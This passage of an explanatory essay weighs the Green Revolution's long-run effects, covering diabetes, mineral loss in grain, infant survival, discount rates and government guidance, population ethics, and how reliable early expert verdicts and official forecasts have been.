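Sekhri and Shastry attribute the rise in diabetes to diet. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024), Sekhri said that Indians had relied on millet, barley and sorghum before white rice and wheat became the staples. The exposed group ate about 77 more calories a day, more than half of them from carbohydrates, and farmers in their districts grew fewer pulses. The rise in diabetes also seems concentrated in households that eat mostly rice, but a stricter comparison between households in the same district does not show this clearly.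 Sekhri and Shastry call the evidence on diet suggestive.

The older men also ate the new staples, but only from later in life, so the comparison measures the effect of starting on them in the womb or early childhood. It would miss any harm to people who switched as adults.

This harm could not have shown up early. The first exposed men were 38 or 39 in the 2004–05 survey, but only 20 in 1986, twenty years after the seeds arrived. Diabetes caused by diet is still rare at 20, so the same comparison in 1986 would almost certainly have found nothing. India's national family health survey also did not combine blood tests with a record of each person's district until 2015–16, when the first exposed men were about 50.

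Sekhri and Shastry found no effect on cancer, asthma or tuberculosis, which fits their explanation because diet is not a main cause of those diseases. An earlier version of the study, described in Wellesley College's *Nutrition Shock*, also reported more heart disease, but the published summary mentions only diabetes. The researchers found no significant effect on any of these conditions among women. Sekhri suggests that the women were still too young, since women tend to develop diabetes after menopause, or that the diet affects women differently. New data could soon help decide between these explanations, because the first exposed women turned 60 in 2026.

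The result for men also warrants caution. When interviewers went back to most of the same people in 2011–12, the estimate was 1.4 points and no longer distinguishable from zero, even though the effect should have been easier to see, since diabetes becomes more common with age. The blood tests of 2015–16 again showed more diabetes among exposed men, but Sekhri and Shastry counted a man as diabetic at a lower blood sugar level than the American Diabetes Association does.

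The men with diabetes might also include some who would have died as babies without the new seeds. To test whether this explained the result, Sekhri and Shastry used Bharadwaj and colleagues' estimates to work out how many extra boys had survived, assumed the worst case in which all of them later developed diabetes, and removed that many men with diabetes from the sample. The two estimates fell to 1.5 and 2.8 points but remained statistically significant. When they removed the poorest men with diabetes first, the estimates fell to 1.1 and 1.5, and the second was no longer significant. Extra survivors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the result depends on a small number of cases, since these changes came from removing only 11 men.

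### Zinc and iron

The grain itself may have become less nourishing. The Bhutanese's *The Toxic Legacy of the Green Revolution* cites research that found zinc in Indian rice fell by 33 percent and iron by 27 percent. In wheat, zinc fell by 30 percent and iron by 19 percent. With that loss of zinc in rice, a person would have to eat about 50 percent more rice to get the same amount.

Indians as a whole may still have got as much of these minerals from their fields as before, or more. Punjab's rice yield more than tripled, so even with 27 percent less iron in each kilo, a hectare would yield more than twice as much iron. The people most likely to lose are those who ate the same amount of rice as before, or who replaced millet and pulses with it. The figures cover only the grain, so showing harm would require measuring how much zinc and iron people absorbed from their whole diet, and whether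 more of them became deficient. Researchers also cannot tell whether the breeding or the soil is responsible for the lower mineral content unless they grow old and new varieties side by side in the same soil.

The same newspaper article reports that arsenic in rice rose by 1,493 percent, or about sixteenfold. The danger depends on the starting level, which may have been tiny. Wells may be a bigger source of exposure than rice. *Arsenic and Water* finds that a household's access to groundwater predicts its exposure to arsenic better than local rice growing or fertiliser use does, especially on the Gangetic Plain.

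### Adding up a lifetime

These findings do not contradict one another. The survival studies compare babies born in places with more and less of the new seed, so their estimates of lives saved already subtract babies killed by fertiliser near their homes. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe their estimate as net of fertiliser for this reason. Subtracting Brainerd and Menon's deaths from the lives saved would therefore count most of them twice. The exception is pollution that rivers carry to places with little of the new seed, which raises deaths in the comparison group and makes the seed look better than it was.

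A study that stops at a child's first birthday can't measure diabetes that develops later. A boy who survived infancy in 1970 because his mother had enough to eat counts as a success in the infant mortality figures, even if the same rice-heavy diet gave him diabetes at 38.

In groundwater-rich districts, HYVs covered about 8 percentage points more land. Bharadwaj and colleagues' estimate implies that this increase would save about 2 infants per 1,000 births, and von der Goltz and colleagues' estimate for all 37 countries implies about 5. Sekhri and Shastry's figures imply 20 or 39 extra cases of diabetes per 1,000 men. In this rough comparison, if a case of diabetes counts the same as an infant death, the harm looks at least four times as large as the benefit.

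But an infant who dies loses a whole life, while a man who develops diabetes at 40 dies some years early and has worse health until then. How much he loses depends heavily on whether he gets treatment. The table assumes that each infant death takes away 60 years of life, and shows how many healthy years each case of diabetes would have to take away for the harm to cancel the benefit.

| Infants saved per 1,000 births | If 20 extra men have diabetes | If 39 extra men have diabetes |
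|---|---|---|
| 2 (Indian estimate) | 6 years | 3 years |
| 5 (estimate for 37 countries) | 15 years | 8 years |

For men in these districts, the harm from diabetes could plausibly outweigh the infant lives saved if the less favourable Indian figures are right, but probably does not if the more favourable ones are. For women, the present evidence shows no added diabetes to weigh against the lives saved. This comparison is crude because all four inputs are uncertain and the survival estimates cover both sexes, although boys gained more. It also leaves out older children and adults whom better food kept alive.

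A full account of lifetime health would follow the same people from birth to death and record when they died and how many years they spent ill. It would have to establish whether the new diet caused extra cases of diabetes or made people who would have developed it anyway ill sooner, since someone who falls ill at 40 instead of 50 loses much less than someone who would otherwise never have fallen ill. It would also need to include illnesses among farm workers who handled pesticides, about which there is very little evidence.

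Measuring health in years of healthy life involves a value judgment, because it treats the death of a newborn as much worse than the death of a 45-year-old parent. Some people would reverse that ranking, because the parent has children to feed and plans that death cuts short. Medical data cannot settle that disagreement, but an analyst can report deaths and illnesses separately for each age so that readers can apply their own weights.

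## How far ahead should a verdict look, and how should people not yet born count?

Punjab's big harvests began in the 1960s, and many of its wells ran dry decades later. To weigh gains and losses that far apart, economists *discount* them, reducing each future gain or loss by a fixed percentage, the *discount rate*, for every year until it arrives. At 3 percent, grain worth 100 next year counts as about 97 today, and the same grain in 50 years counts as about 23. The *present value* is the sum of the discounted gains minus the discounted losses.

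Suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year in years 1 to 30, then causes harms worth 15 a year in years 31 to 80, after allowing for inflation.

| Discount rate | Benefits | Harms | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 750 | −450 |
| 2% | 224 | 260 | −36 |
| 3% | 196 | 159 | +37 |
| 7% | 124 | 27 | +97 |

The present value of this technology changes sign at a discount rate near 2.4 percent, so two analysts could agree on every fact about it and still reach opposite verdicts because one discounts at 2 percent and the other at 3.

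Anyone who judges the technology in year 30 by only what has happened so far will find it beneficial at any discount rate. Total harms equal total benefits in year 50 without discounting, and in year 70 at a discount rate of 2 percent. For dwarf wheat in Punjab, year 30 was about 1996, the year before the state made farm electricity free.

### What goes into the rate

In 1928 the British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey worked out how much a country should save for its future. Economists derive a discount rate from his work, known as the Ramsey formula:

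discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity × growth)

*Pure time preference* is the yearly reduction in how much a person's wellbeing counts, merely because it comes later. Whether later wellbeing should count less is a moral question. The empirical questions are how impatient people are and how likely a catastrophe is to leave nobody alive to enjoy the benefit.

The *elasticity* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. It plays the same role in comparing people living at different times as the power does in distributional weights. Economists can estimate it from the risks people accept or from how steeply governments tax high incomes, but how much priority poorer people deserve is still partly a moral choice. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the British Treasury, recommends 1.25 for both purposes. At that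 value, extra money for someone with half of another person's income counts 2.4 times as much.

*Growth* is the expected yearly rise in consumption per person. If it is 1.5 percent, people in 50 years will be about 2.1 times as rich as today. With an elasticity of 1.25, an extra unit of money will then do 39 percent as much good as it does now. A pure time preference of 0.5 percent reduces its weight further, to 31 percent.

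Forecasting growth is an empirical task, but someone must first decide whose growth to forecast. A national average can rise while farmers with failing wells get poorer. If their consumption fell by 1 percent a year, the formula would give a discount rate of 0.5 + 1.25 × (−1), or −0.75 percent, so a loss to them would count for more the later it came.

A technology as large as the Green Revolution also changes the growth rate, so analysts judging it cannot take that rate as given. Freeman and Groom recommend that the government set aside standard discount rates for such "transformational" projects and estimate the effects on people's wellbeing directly.

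### Ethics or interest rates?

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later people's enjoyment for less. The economist Nicholas Stern took nearly the same position in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He set pure time preference at 0.1 percent, solely to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With an elasticity of 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent, which gives the example a present value of −110.

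Supporters of this position argue that when people are born, like where they are born, makes no difference to how much hunger hurts them. Critics reply that it requires too much of people alive today. If a small sacrifice now could bring a tiny benefit to every later generation, the total benefit would be enormous, and present people would have to keep giving until they were poor. A higher elasticity reduces the sacrifice required when later people are richer, because extra money benefits them less. But it also raises the discount rate, so someone who cares a lot about equality may give less weight to distant harms.

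The American economist William Nordhaus objected that Stern's discount rate was far below what people earn on their investments. In 2007 he used a pure time preference of 1.5 percent and an elasticity of 2, which give a rate of 5.5 percent if growth is about 2 percent. At that rate, an investment of 100 grows to more than 1,450 in 50 years. If spending 100 today would prevent less damage than that, future people would be better off if the money were invested instead. At Nordhaus's rate, the example is worth +94.

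This is a strong argument if someone actually makes the investment and leaves it to the people who suffer the harm. In the example, people who saved all the benefits at 3 percent would have 476 in year 30, and 386 would cover all the later harms. If they had spent half the benefits, they would have only 238, too little to cover the harms. Market rates also reflect the choices of people who are alive and have money to invest, so the rates of 1970 could not reflect the choices of people born in 2040.

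Nobody knows the right discount rate for the distant future. In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that an analyst should therefore average the discounted values under each possible rate, instead of averaging the rates. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. A loss of 100 a century from now counts as 37 at the low rate and about 0.1 at the high one. The average is 18.5, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 percent. For a loss next year, the equivalent rate is 3.9 percent. The equivalent rate declines with time because the high-rate case soon contributes almost nothing to the average.

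In the example, discounting at the 4 percent midpoint gives +74, but averaging the present values at 1 and 7 percent gives −41. The result depends heavily on how likely the low rate is. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary swings in growth were too small and too brief to lower the long-run discount rate much. The possibility of a permanent drop in growth reduced it by 0.75 percentage points over a century.

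### What governments use

The United States recently moved from high discount rates to a low one and back. Under 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, federal agencies evaluated new regulations using rates of 3 and 7 percent, the higher of which represented the return on private capital. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted a central rate of 2 percent. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) starts from the yield on ten-year government bonds, which averaged 1.7 percent above inflation over 30 years, and adds 0.3 points to account for a different measure of inflation.

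OMB also dropped the 7 percent rate. When a regulation displaced private investment, agencies would instead count each dollar of lost investment as more than a dollar, a method that *Circular A-4* (2025), a journal article on the revision, calls the shadow price of capital. This accounts for lost investment without applying a high discount rate to every distant harm.

Agencies began applying the new circular to proposed rules in March 2024, and OMB withdrew it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump had ordered a return to the 2003 version in an executive order on deregulation. The Environmental Protection Agency then removed a link to the 2 percent guidance from one of its tools, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025)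 restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes. The technology in the example would fail at the 2 percent rate of 2023 but pass at both rates that replaced it.

Britain has moved the other way. Since 2003 the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public projects, has based its discount rate on the Ramsey formula instead of market returns. The rate was 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, the sum of 0.5 for pure time preference, 2 for growth with an elasticity of 1, and 1 for catastrophic risk. It fell to 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that. Since 2018 the Treasury has ignored effects beyond 125 years.

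Freeman and Groom found that the growth figure was based on data from 1949 to 1999 and was out of date. They lowered it to 1.5 percent, raised the elasticity to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point because rare economic disasters make savings more valuable. That gave 1.875 percent, which they rounded up to 2 after looking at bond yields and other countries' practice. They then added one percentage point for risk, because most public projects bring the largest benefits in good times, when people need the money least.

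In September 2026 the Treasury said it would cut its main rate to 3 percent (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026), and the autumn budget confirmed the cut. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 2.5 percent from year 31 and 2.25 percent from year 76. The example is worth +46 on the old British schedule and +21 on theirs. Without the extra percentage point for risk, it would be worth −66, so the verdict depends on how closely the technology's effects follow the economy's ups and downs.

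Freeman and Groom also advise against testing several discount rates, because they want the Treasury to commit to one view of social welfare. For projects that affect several generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted gains and losses over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. In the example, readers would see thirty years of +10 followed by fifty years of −15, a pattern they couldn't see from a single present value.

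### Can money replace an aquifer?

Discounting treats a loss of water as equivalent to some loss of money. In 1977 the economist John Hartwick worked out when a country can use up a natural resource without making later generations poorer. It must invest all the profit from the resource in other forms of wealth, such as machines or schools, and these must be able to replace the resource.

Some of the proceeds went into lasting assets such as brick houses, roads and schools, but Punjab also spent heavily on electricity for pumping, and it could not use that money to replace the water. To apply Hartwick's rule, an analyst would have to compare the value of the water lost each year with the value of what people built or learned using the profits.

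Whether other wealth can replace groundwater depends on how the water is used. If Punjab's income came from factories, it could buy rice from wetter states such as West Bengal. Towns could pipe in drinking water from rivers, at a cost. Groundwater is hardest to replace in a drought, when canals may also run low and neighbouring regions may have no grain to spare. Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate, 1.5 percent, for projects that protect society in its worst years. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, but a full aquifer offers similar protection.

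Water may also become more valuable as people get richer and aquifers shrink. Freeman and Groom support raising the price of natural goods in such calculations as fast as income grows, unless better evidence is available. If the harms in the example were losses of natural goods and their price rose by 1.5 percent a year, discounting at 3 percent would give −144 instead of +37. Including this price rise changes the result more than choosing between discount rates of 2 and 3 percent, though public arguments about the future mostly concern the discount rate.

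Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are permanent. A depleted aquifer can refill if people pump less than nature replaces, unless the ground has compacted or salt water has seeped in. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), officials take extra steps when a project causes practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations over more than 50 years. For irreversible losses, Freeman and Groom recommend *real options* methods, which put a value on waiting until more is known.

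Suppose pumping an aquifer dry today would bring a profit of 100. There is an even chance that later generations will badly need the water, and losing it would then cost them 180 in present value. The expected gain is 100 − 90, or 10, so pumping now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose that in ten years people will know whether they need the water, and that pumping then would be worth 75 in present value. If they wait, they have an even chance of gaining 75 and otherwise keep the water. The expected gain from waiting is 37.5, so waiting is better even though pumping now passes the test.

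Waiting can also do harm, though. India was short of food after the drought of 1966, and a better harvest ten years later could not undo the harm to a family that went hungry that year. The case for waiting was much stronger in 1997, when Punjab made pumping free, because India no longer faced famine and officials already knew that farmers were overdrawing the aquifer.

### Harm to people who would not otherwise exist

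All these calculations treat the people of 2040 as if they would exist whatever farmers did in 1966. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this is wrong. Who is born depends on when each child is conceived, and a delay of even a month would usually produce a different child. The Green Revolution changed people's incomes, where they looked for work and whom they married. Most people now living in Punjab would therefore not exist if the Green Revolution had not happened.

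Suppose the family well of a woman born there in 2000 has run dry. If farmers had kept the old seeds and pumped less, her parents would probably have had different children, or never have met. As long as her life is worth living, the depletion has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been, because she would not otherwise have existed. It is therefore hard to say whom the depletion harmed, a difficulty philosophers call the *non-identity problem*.

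The problem affects gains as much as losses. If farm profits paid for the woman's school, the Green Revolution did not make her better off than she would otherwise have been, either. Likewise, many of the men whose diabetes may have come from the new diet would not have existed without the new seeds.

Parfit proposed comparing outcomes instead of individuals. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who could have lived instead. On this principle, leaving Punjab a dry aquifer is bad even if no particular person can complain. A claim of benefit to "people living in Punjab in 2026" makes sense in the same way, because it compares whoever lives there now with whoever would have lived there otherwise.

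Some philosophers find it strange to condemn an act that has no victim. They prefer to say that an act harms people if it causes them to live below some standard, such as having safe water, even if they would not otherwise exist. On this view, the woman has a complaint. But in a very poor district almost any child will fall below some such standard, so the view implies that parents there harm their children just by having them. The view also gives no reason to protect water that people could lose without falling below the standard.

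The problem does not arise for people who were already alive. A farmer born in 1950 would have existed with or without dwarf wheat, and could see the wells fail at age 60. It also does not arise for today's children when governments decide how much water to leave them. A girl who is ten in 2026 exists whatever governments decide, and could still be farming when the wells run dry.

### 223 million people

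Parfit's principle applies only when both outcomes contain the same number of people. Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have meant 223 million more people in 2010, so in a sense that many people were never born because the new seeds came on time. This figure is a net difference, and most people conceived after the 1960s would have been different people if the seeds had come later, so the number of people who would have existed only with the delay is far larger.

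On the *total view*, the better outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Developing countries had roughly 5.5 billion people in 2010, so the delayed world would have had about 4 percent more people. It would have had more total wellbeing that year if average wellbeing had been less than about 4 percent lower. Gollin and colleagues estimate the loss of income at $1,273 per person, or 17 percent, which implies an average income of about $7,500.

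The share of wellbeing people lose when their income falls by 17 percent depends on how much income makes a life worth living. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If life is worth living above $500 a year, the loss is about 7 percent, and the on-time Green Revolution is better. If the threshold is $50, the loss is 3.7 percent, and the delayed world is slightly better because it has more people. Hardly anyone could survive on $50 a year, so the total view probably favours what actually happened. But the calculation is crude because it treats income as the only source of wellbeing and ignores everyone born after 2010.

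The main objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of one trillion. A population of 1.001 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each has slightly more, so the total view ranks it higher, even though every life in it is barely worth living.

The *average view* ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person. It clearly favours the on-time Green Revolution, because people were richer and the missing 223 million do not count as a loss. But the view also implies that if everyone alive were in agony, adding a person with a terrible life who suffered slightly less would be an improvement, because it would raise the average.

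On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Never being born is not worse for anyone, so the 223 million count neither for nor against the Green Revolution. Many people find this natural, especially since the fall in births came partly from parents' own choices. An infant who died for lack of food does count, because that child existed and lost a life. The main objection is the non-identity problem. If only effects on people who would exist either way matter, most of the damage to Punjab's water in 2040 will not count, and neither will most of the benefits.

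### Gains that come too late

The Green Revolution's gains mostly came before its late harms. Many historians think that with some older technologies, the harms came first. Skeletons from many early farming sites are shorter and show more signs of disease and poor nutrition than those of earlier hunter-gatherers, although the pattern varies between regions. Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn’t always good*, accepts that new technology has usually made people better off over the past 250 years, but calls the outcomes of early farming "overwhelmingly worse". Farming spread anyway because it fed more people on the same land, and the larger farming populations could drive hunter-gatherers out.

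Early farming might still have been an improvement on the total view, because many more people lived, but on the average view it was a decline that lasted for many generations. The person-affecting view gives no way to weigh modern comforts against the first farmers' hardship, since nobody alive today would have existed without farming.

British factory workers waited decades, rather than millennia, for large wage gains. The economic historian Robert Allen reports in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then grew much faster, but many workers had already died after spending their lives in crowded, unhealthy towns. Some might have been even poorer without the factories, because the population was growing fast.

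Discounting counts against technologies whose gains come late. At 3 percent a year, a gain a hundred years away counts for about a twentieth of its size. Even at 0.1 percent, the rate Stern uses for pure time preference alone, a gain five thousand years away counts for less than a hundredth. So anyone who calls the invention of farming beneficial because of modern living standards is giving later people's wellbeing almost full weight and accepting that their gains can make up for other people's losses.

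Those losers never received compensation. People who gain early can invest some of their profits for those who lose later, but nobody today can send food back to the first farmers. Some peoples had no later gain. Yglesias gives the example of the Inca, whose society did not survive the arrival of European ships.

Modern governments, unlike early farmers, can borrow to support people who lose their livelihoods and let later, richer taxpayers repay the debt. This moves some of the eventual gain to the generation that suffers the losses. But if the expected growth doesn't come, later taxpayers inherit the debt without the extra income meant to repay it.

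## Can early verdicts on a technology be trusted?

A verdict can include only the effects that people have noticed when it is made, whatever discount rate it uses. Researchers have found new effects of the Green Revolution in every decade since 1970, and expert opinion has swung from hope to gloom and partly back. Some of the effects that early judges missed did not exist yet, but others had already begun and people had warned about them.

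### Hope and doubt in 1970

The Nobel committee praised Borlaug for a hope, which is hard to prove wrong, but Borlaug made more specific claims in his lecture. Some critics were already saying that the Green Revolution had created more problems than it solved, and he replied that problems of abundance were far better than famine. His forecast of enough food for thirty years held up well, as Asia's grain harvest grew faster than its population over that time. But he did not consider how quickly rain would refill the aquifers when he welcomed the rush to drill wells and estimated that India had developed less than half of its irrigation potential.

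Four months earlier, the Harvard economist Walter Falcon had been gloomier in a paper for the American Agricultural Economics Association's *Seminar Papers* (1970). He accepted that harvests had grown spectacularly in places, but the new seeds covered less than a tenth of Asia's rice land and less than a quarter of its wheat land.

Falcon called the difficulties of selling the extra grain "second-generation" problems. In the Pakistani province of Sind, the rice harvest of 1969 overwhelmed the railway, and sacks lay uncovered at the stations. West Pakistan's government had tied up more than $100 million the year before to support a wheat price nearly twice the world level. Falcon's "third-generation" problems were unemployment and inequality. Like other critics, he expected large farmers to gain first and spend their profits on land and tractors. He also wrote that the income gap between West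 and East Pakistan "threatens to tear the country apart".

East Pakistan broke away as Bangladesh the next year, although disputes over language, elections and political power contributed more than wheat did. Falcon's forecast about farmers was less accurate, even in the country he knew best. Chaudhry (1982), in *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes*, concluded that income gaps in rural Pakistan had narrowed between small and large farms and between richer and poorer farming regions.

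Falcon did not mention falling water tables either. He wanted much more irrigation and thought a reliable water supply was perhaps the most promising way to help small farmers. But he also advised several Asian governments to lower their grain prices. Following that advice would probably have saved a lot of groundwater in Indian Punjab, where guaranteed grain purchases later drove much of the pumping.

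### The gloom of the 1970s

Other early verdicts, such as Griffin's and Pearse's, were even gloomier. William Thiesenhusen, of the University of Wisconsin, predicted that Latin American incomes would be even more unequal by the end of the decade unless governments acted, though he did not blame the seeds. FAO planners feared that population growth was overtaking food production again, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *It's a Revolution All Right*, a journalist's report from about 1971. They could not know that the largest gains from breeding would come in the 1980s and 1990s.

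Many of the pessimists described what they saw correctly, but an accurate description could still be wrong as a forecast. Osmani (1993), in *Growth and Entitlements*, reports that until the mid-1970s researchers almost always found the new varieties mainly on large and medium-sized farms, while almost all later studies found that small farmers had caught up. By then, small farmers had watched their neighbours' harvests for years, so the seeds seemed less risky, and credit was easier to get. In Punjab, farm credit societies lent about as much per hectare as the Indian average in 1960–61, but twice the average in 1977–78.

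Early evidence on wages was misleading for a similar reason. Ruttan (2002), in *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*, cites a study of north India that at first found no significant effect on the demand for farm labour, although wages there later rose. When only a few farmers grow a new crop, they can sell the extra grain without lowering its price and hire workers without raising wages, so the owners of those farms take most of the gain. Labourers and consumers benefit once many farmers adopt the crop, so a study of the first few years tends to make the technology look more unequal than it becomes.

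Ruttan, who organised the session at which Falcon spoke, judges the pessimists more harshly than Osmani does. He says many of them relied on casual observation and limited data, and that better research had largely answered their fears by the mid-1970s. Some of that evidence was available by 1970, the year of Falcon's paper, when the survey came out showing that Pakistan's smallest farms were only slightly behind the largest in adopting Mexican wheat.

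By around 1990 many economists had changed their minds, but not all had returned to the optimism of 1970. Osmani concluded that the Green Revolution had been "a friend of the poor after all", mainly by raising their ability to earn and buy food, and less by making food more plentiful. He was arguing against Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst, who had written in 1989 that small farmers, tenants and labourers each seemed to benefit, yet the total gain for the poor looked negligible.

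Early negative verdicts still appear in popular writing, sometimes distorted. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that supports genetically modified crops, quotes the writer Charles Mann as saying that four out of five of the more than 300 academic studies published between 1970 and 1989 were "negative". The figure matches Freebairn's count, but Freebairn counted studies that found growing inequality, not studies that judged the Green Revolution harmful.

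### What later research added

Environmental damage became central to the debate much later than inequality did. CGIAR, the network of international crop research centres, published its own critical review, *Environmental Impacts of Productivity-Enhancing Crop Research*, in 2001, after experts debated the evidence at a workshop the year before. By 2001, Punjab's officials had known for 17 years that much of the state was overdrawing its groundwater.

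The large income estimates came later still, and changed as the researchers revised them. In an early version of their work, presented in 2016, Gollin and his co-authors credited the new varieties, directly or indirectly, with up to four-fifths of all economic growth in the developing world from 1960 to 2000, according to tutor2u's *The Green Revolution and Long Term Economic Growth* (2016). The 2021 version leads with a more cautious estimate of how much a ten-year delay would have reduced incomes. A recent verdict can use better data than an old one, but others may have had less time to find its mistakes.

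Since 2020, evidence on infant deaths has shifted opinion of the Green Revolution in one direction, and evidence on diabetes has shifted it in the other. The table gives rough dates for when researchers with funding could first have measured each effect.

| Effect missing from early verdicts | When researchers could have measured it |
|---|---|
| Falling groundwater in Punjab | From the late 1960s, by checking the same wells every year |
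| Small farmers catching up | From the mid-1970s |
| Fewer infant deaths | From the late 1970s, by asking mothers in districts with known seed use |
| Higher national income | From the 1980s, after countries' growth rates had diverged |
| More diabetes among men born after 1965 | From about 2005, when the oldest were nearly 40 |

The Green Revolution's effect on infant deaths was recognized late mostly because of a failure to collect and combine data, and the delay made the Green Revolution look worse than it was. A similar failure with groundwater data made it look better than it was. No amount of money could have revealed its effect on diabetes in 1980, though laboratory studies or other countries' experience might have given a reason for concern.

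### Warnings that nobody acted on

In January 1968, two months before Gaud coined the phrase "Green Revolution", the geneticist M. S. Swaminathan, a leader of India's wheat programme, addressed the Indian Science Congress in Varanasi. The Asia Society's *Science and Our Agricultural Future* reproduces his warning that "unscientific tapping of underground water" would rapidly exhaust it. He also warned that irrigation without drainage would spoil the soil, that pesticides could cause cancer and other diseases, and that planting one or two varieties over huge areas could lead to crop epidemics like those before the Irish and Bengal famines.

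His full list of warnings has a more mixed record than the one about water alone would suggest. Farmers have exhausted wells in Punjab, and salt has damaged irrigated land in parts of north-western India. The evidence on cancer is thin. Insects and viruses destroyed a lot of rice in the 1970s, but no epidemic has caused a famine like the ones he mentioned.

The warning about epidemics may have proved wrong because people acted on it. In 1970, Borlaug described how Indian breeders were releasing wheats with different kinds of disease resistance, so that one new fungus would be less likely to destroy them all. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm.

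Nobody took comparable steps over water. Johl had given his own warning in 1986. In March 1997, at a congress in Ludhiana, in central Punjab, Swaminathan was still asking for a national policy that would take account of water conservation, according to Down To Earth's *Evergreen options* (1997). Punjab made electricity for pumping free that same year.

The historian Jonathan Harwood argues in *Short-term gains with long-term losses in agricultural development* that the promoters of the Green Revolution ignored most of its harms rather than failing to foresee them. He notes that experts had discussed the social and environmental damage of high-input farming as early as the 1920s and 1930s. In 1969 the economist Clifford Wharton warned that larger harvests would automatically bring new marketing and political problems. Harwood also quotes Borlaug, who later said of the unrest that followed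 his wheats in India, "I wasn't worried a damn bit about equity at that point".

Harwood is convincing about water and the difficulty of selling the grain. But even though someone had predicted a harm, officials could not necessarily have picked out that prediction from all the others. In the same years, respected people predicted that hundreds of millions would starve and that small farmers would lose their land on a vast scale. Officials may also have made a considered choice to put food first after the drought of 1966. That defence does not apply to the decision to make pumping free in 1997, long after the threat of famine had passed.

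Earlier and broader health research might have revealed the diabetes sooner, since neither Falcon nor Swaminathan had listed it as a risk. But more research on Punjab's water would have achieved little by 1997, because nobody who could limit pumping had a strong enough reason to do it.

### Who pays for verdicts?

Much of the favourable evidence has links to CGIAR, whose centres bred many of the new varieties. CGIAR commissioned Evenson and Gollin's study of a hypothetical world that still used the seeds of 1965. Gollin and colleagues disclose that he sat on CGIAR's impact assessment panel while they wrote early drafts of their study of national income. The same panel and the Gates Foundation paid for the study of infant deaths in 37 countries, according to UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*. The institute behind Hazell and Ramasamy's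 work in North Arcot is also a CGIAR centre.

These links are a reason to check the work closely, but they do not show that the results are wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues used different data and also found that the new seeds saved infants in India, though fewer than the CGIAR-funded estimate implies. Sponsors also do not always get the answer they might like. CGIAR commissioned *Modern Varieties, International Agricultural Research, and the Poor* (Lipton and Longhurst, 1985) as part of a review of its own impact, and four years later the same two researchers doubted that the poor had gained much overall. The American aid agency that Gaud had led also paid for part of Falcon's research.

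Funding probably influences which questions researchers ask more than which answers they report. An organisation that breeds crops has reason to pay for studies of yields and lives saved, and less reason to spend decades tracking the health of farm workers who handle pesticides. Even if every published study is honest, the evidence as a whole could cover benefits more thoroughly than harms.

Publicity can add further bias. The headline of UC San Diego's press release says the new seeds saved more than 100 million infants, but the study's main estimate is 3 to 6 million a year by 2000. If the number rose steadily from zero in 1961, the total would be about 60 to 120 million, so the headline would be right only if the true figure were near the top of that range. The press release also repeats the claim that larger harvests saved over a billion people from starvation, which the study did not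 test.

Critics of the Green Revolution have commitments too. Population Connection, an American group that Paul Ehrlich helped found in 1968, campaigns for slower population growth. It objects when people cite the Green Revolution as proof that humanity can invent its way out of every crisis (Population Connection, 2026). John and Babu, who recommend organic farming, write that wheat production in India declined from the 1950s, but by Borlaug's figures the harvest rose from 12.3 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. That error is a reason to check their other claims, but it does not make Punjab's well readings less reliable.

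Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. Population Connection accepts that the Green Revolution prevented catastrophic famines, and Swaminathan warned about groundwater while promoting the new wheat.

### How accurate are official forecasts?

The Green Revolution is a single case, so it cannot show how often early judgements go wrong. Researchers have compared forecasts with results for many smaller decisions.

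Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, examined 28 regulations, mostly American rules on pollution and safety at work. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of them and too low for only three. Forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and when they were wrong they were too low about as often as too high. The high forecasts of total cost therefore do not by themselves show that regulation achieves more for the money than officials expect.

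Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install filters at 10 each, for a total of 1,000. If only 60 comply, the total is 600, and the agency has overestimated both the cost and how much cleaner the air would become. But rules that let firms choose how to cut pollution, for example by trading permits, consistently had lower unit costs than forecast, partly because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had expected.

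Forecasts for public construction projects tend to err in the other direction, by being too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected data on 2,062 public investments, including dams, roads and railways. The average rail project cost about 40 percent more than forecast and delivered about a third less benefit. A railway forecast to bring benefits of 150 at a cost of 100 would bring benefits of about 100 at a cost of 140. Flyvbjerg and Bester blame this on planners' optimism and on promoters who make their projects look good to win approval.

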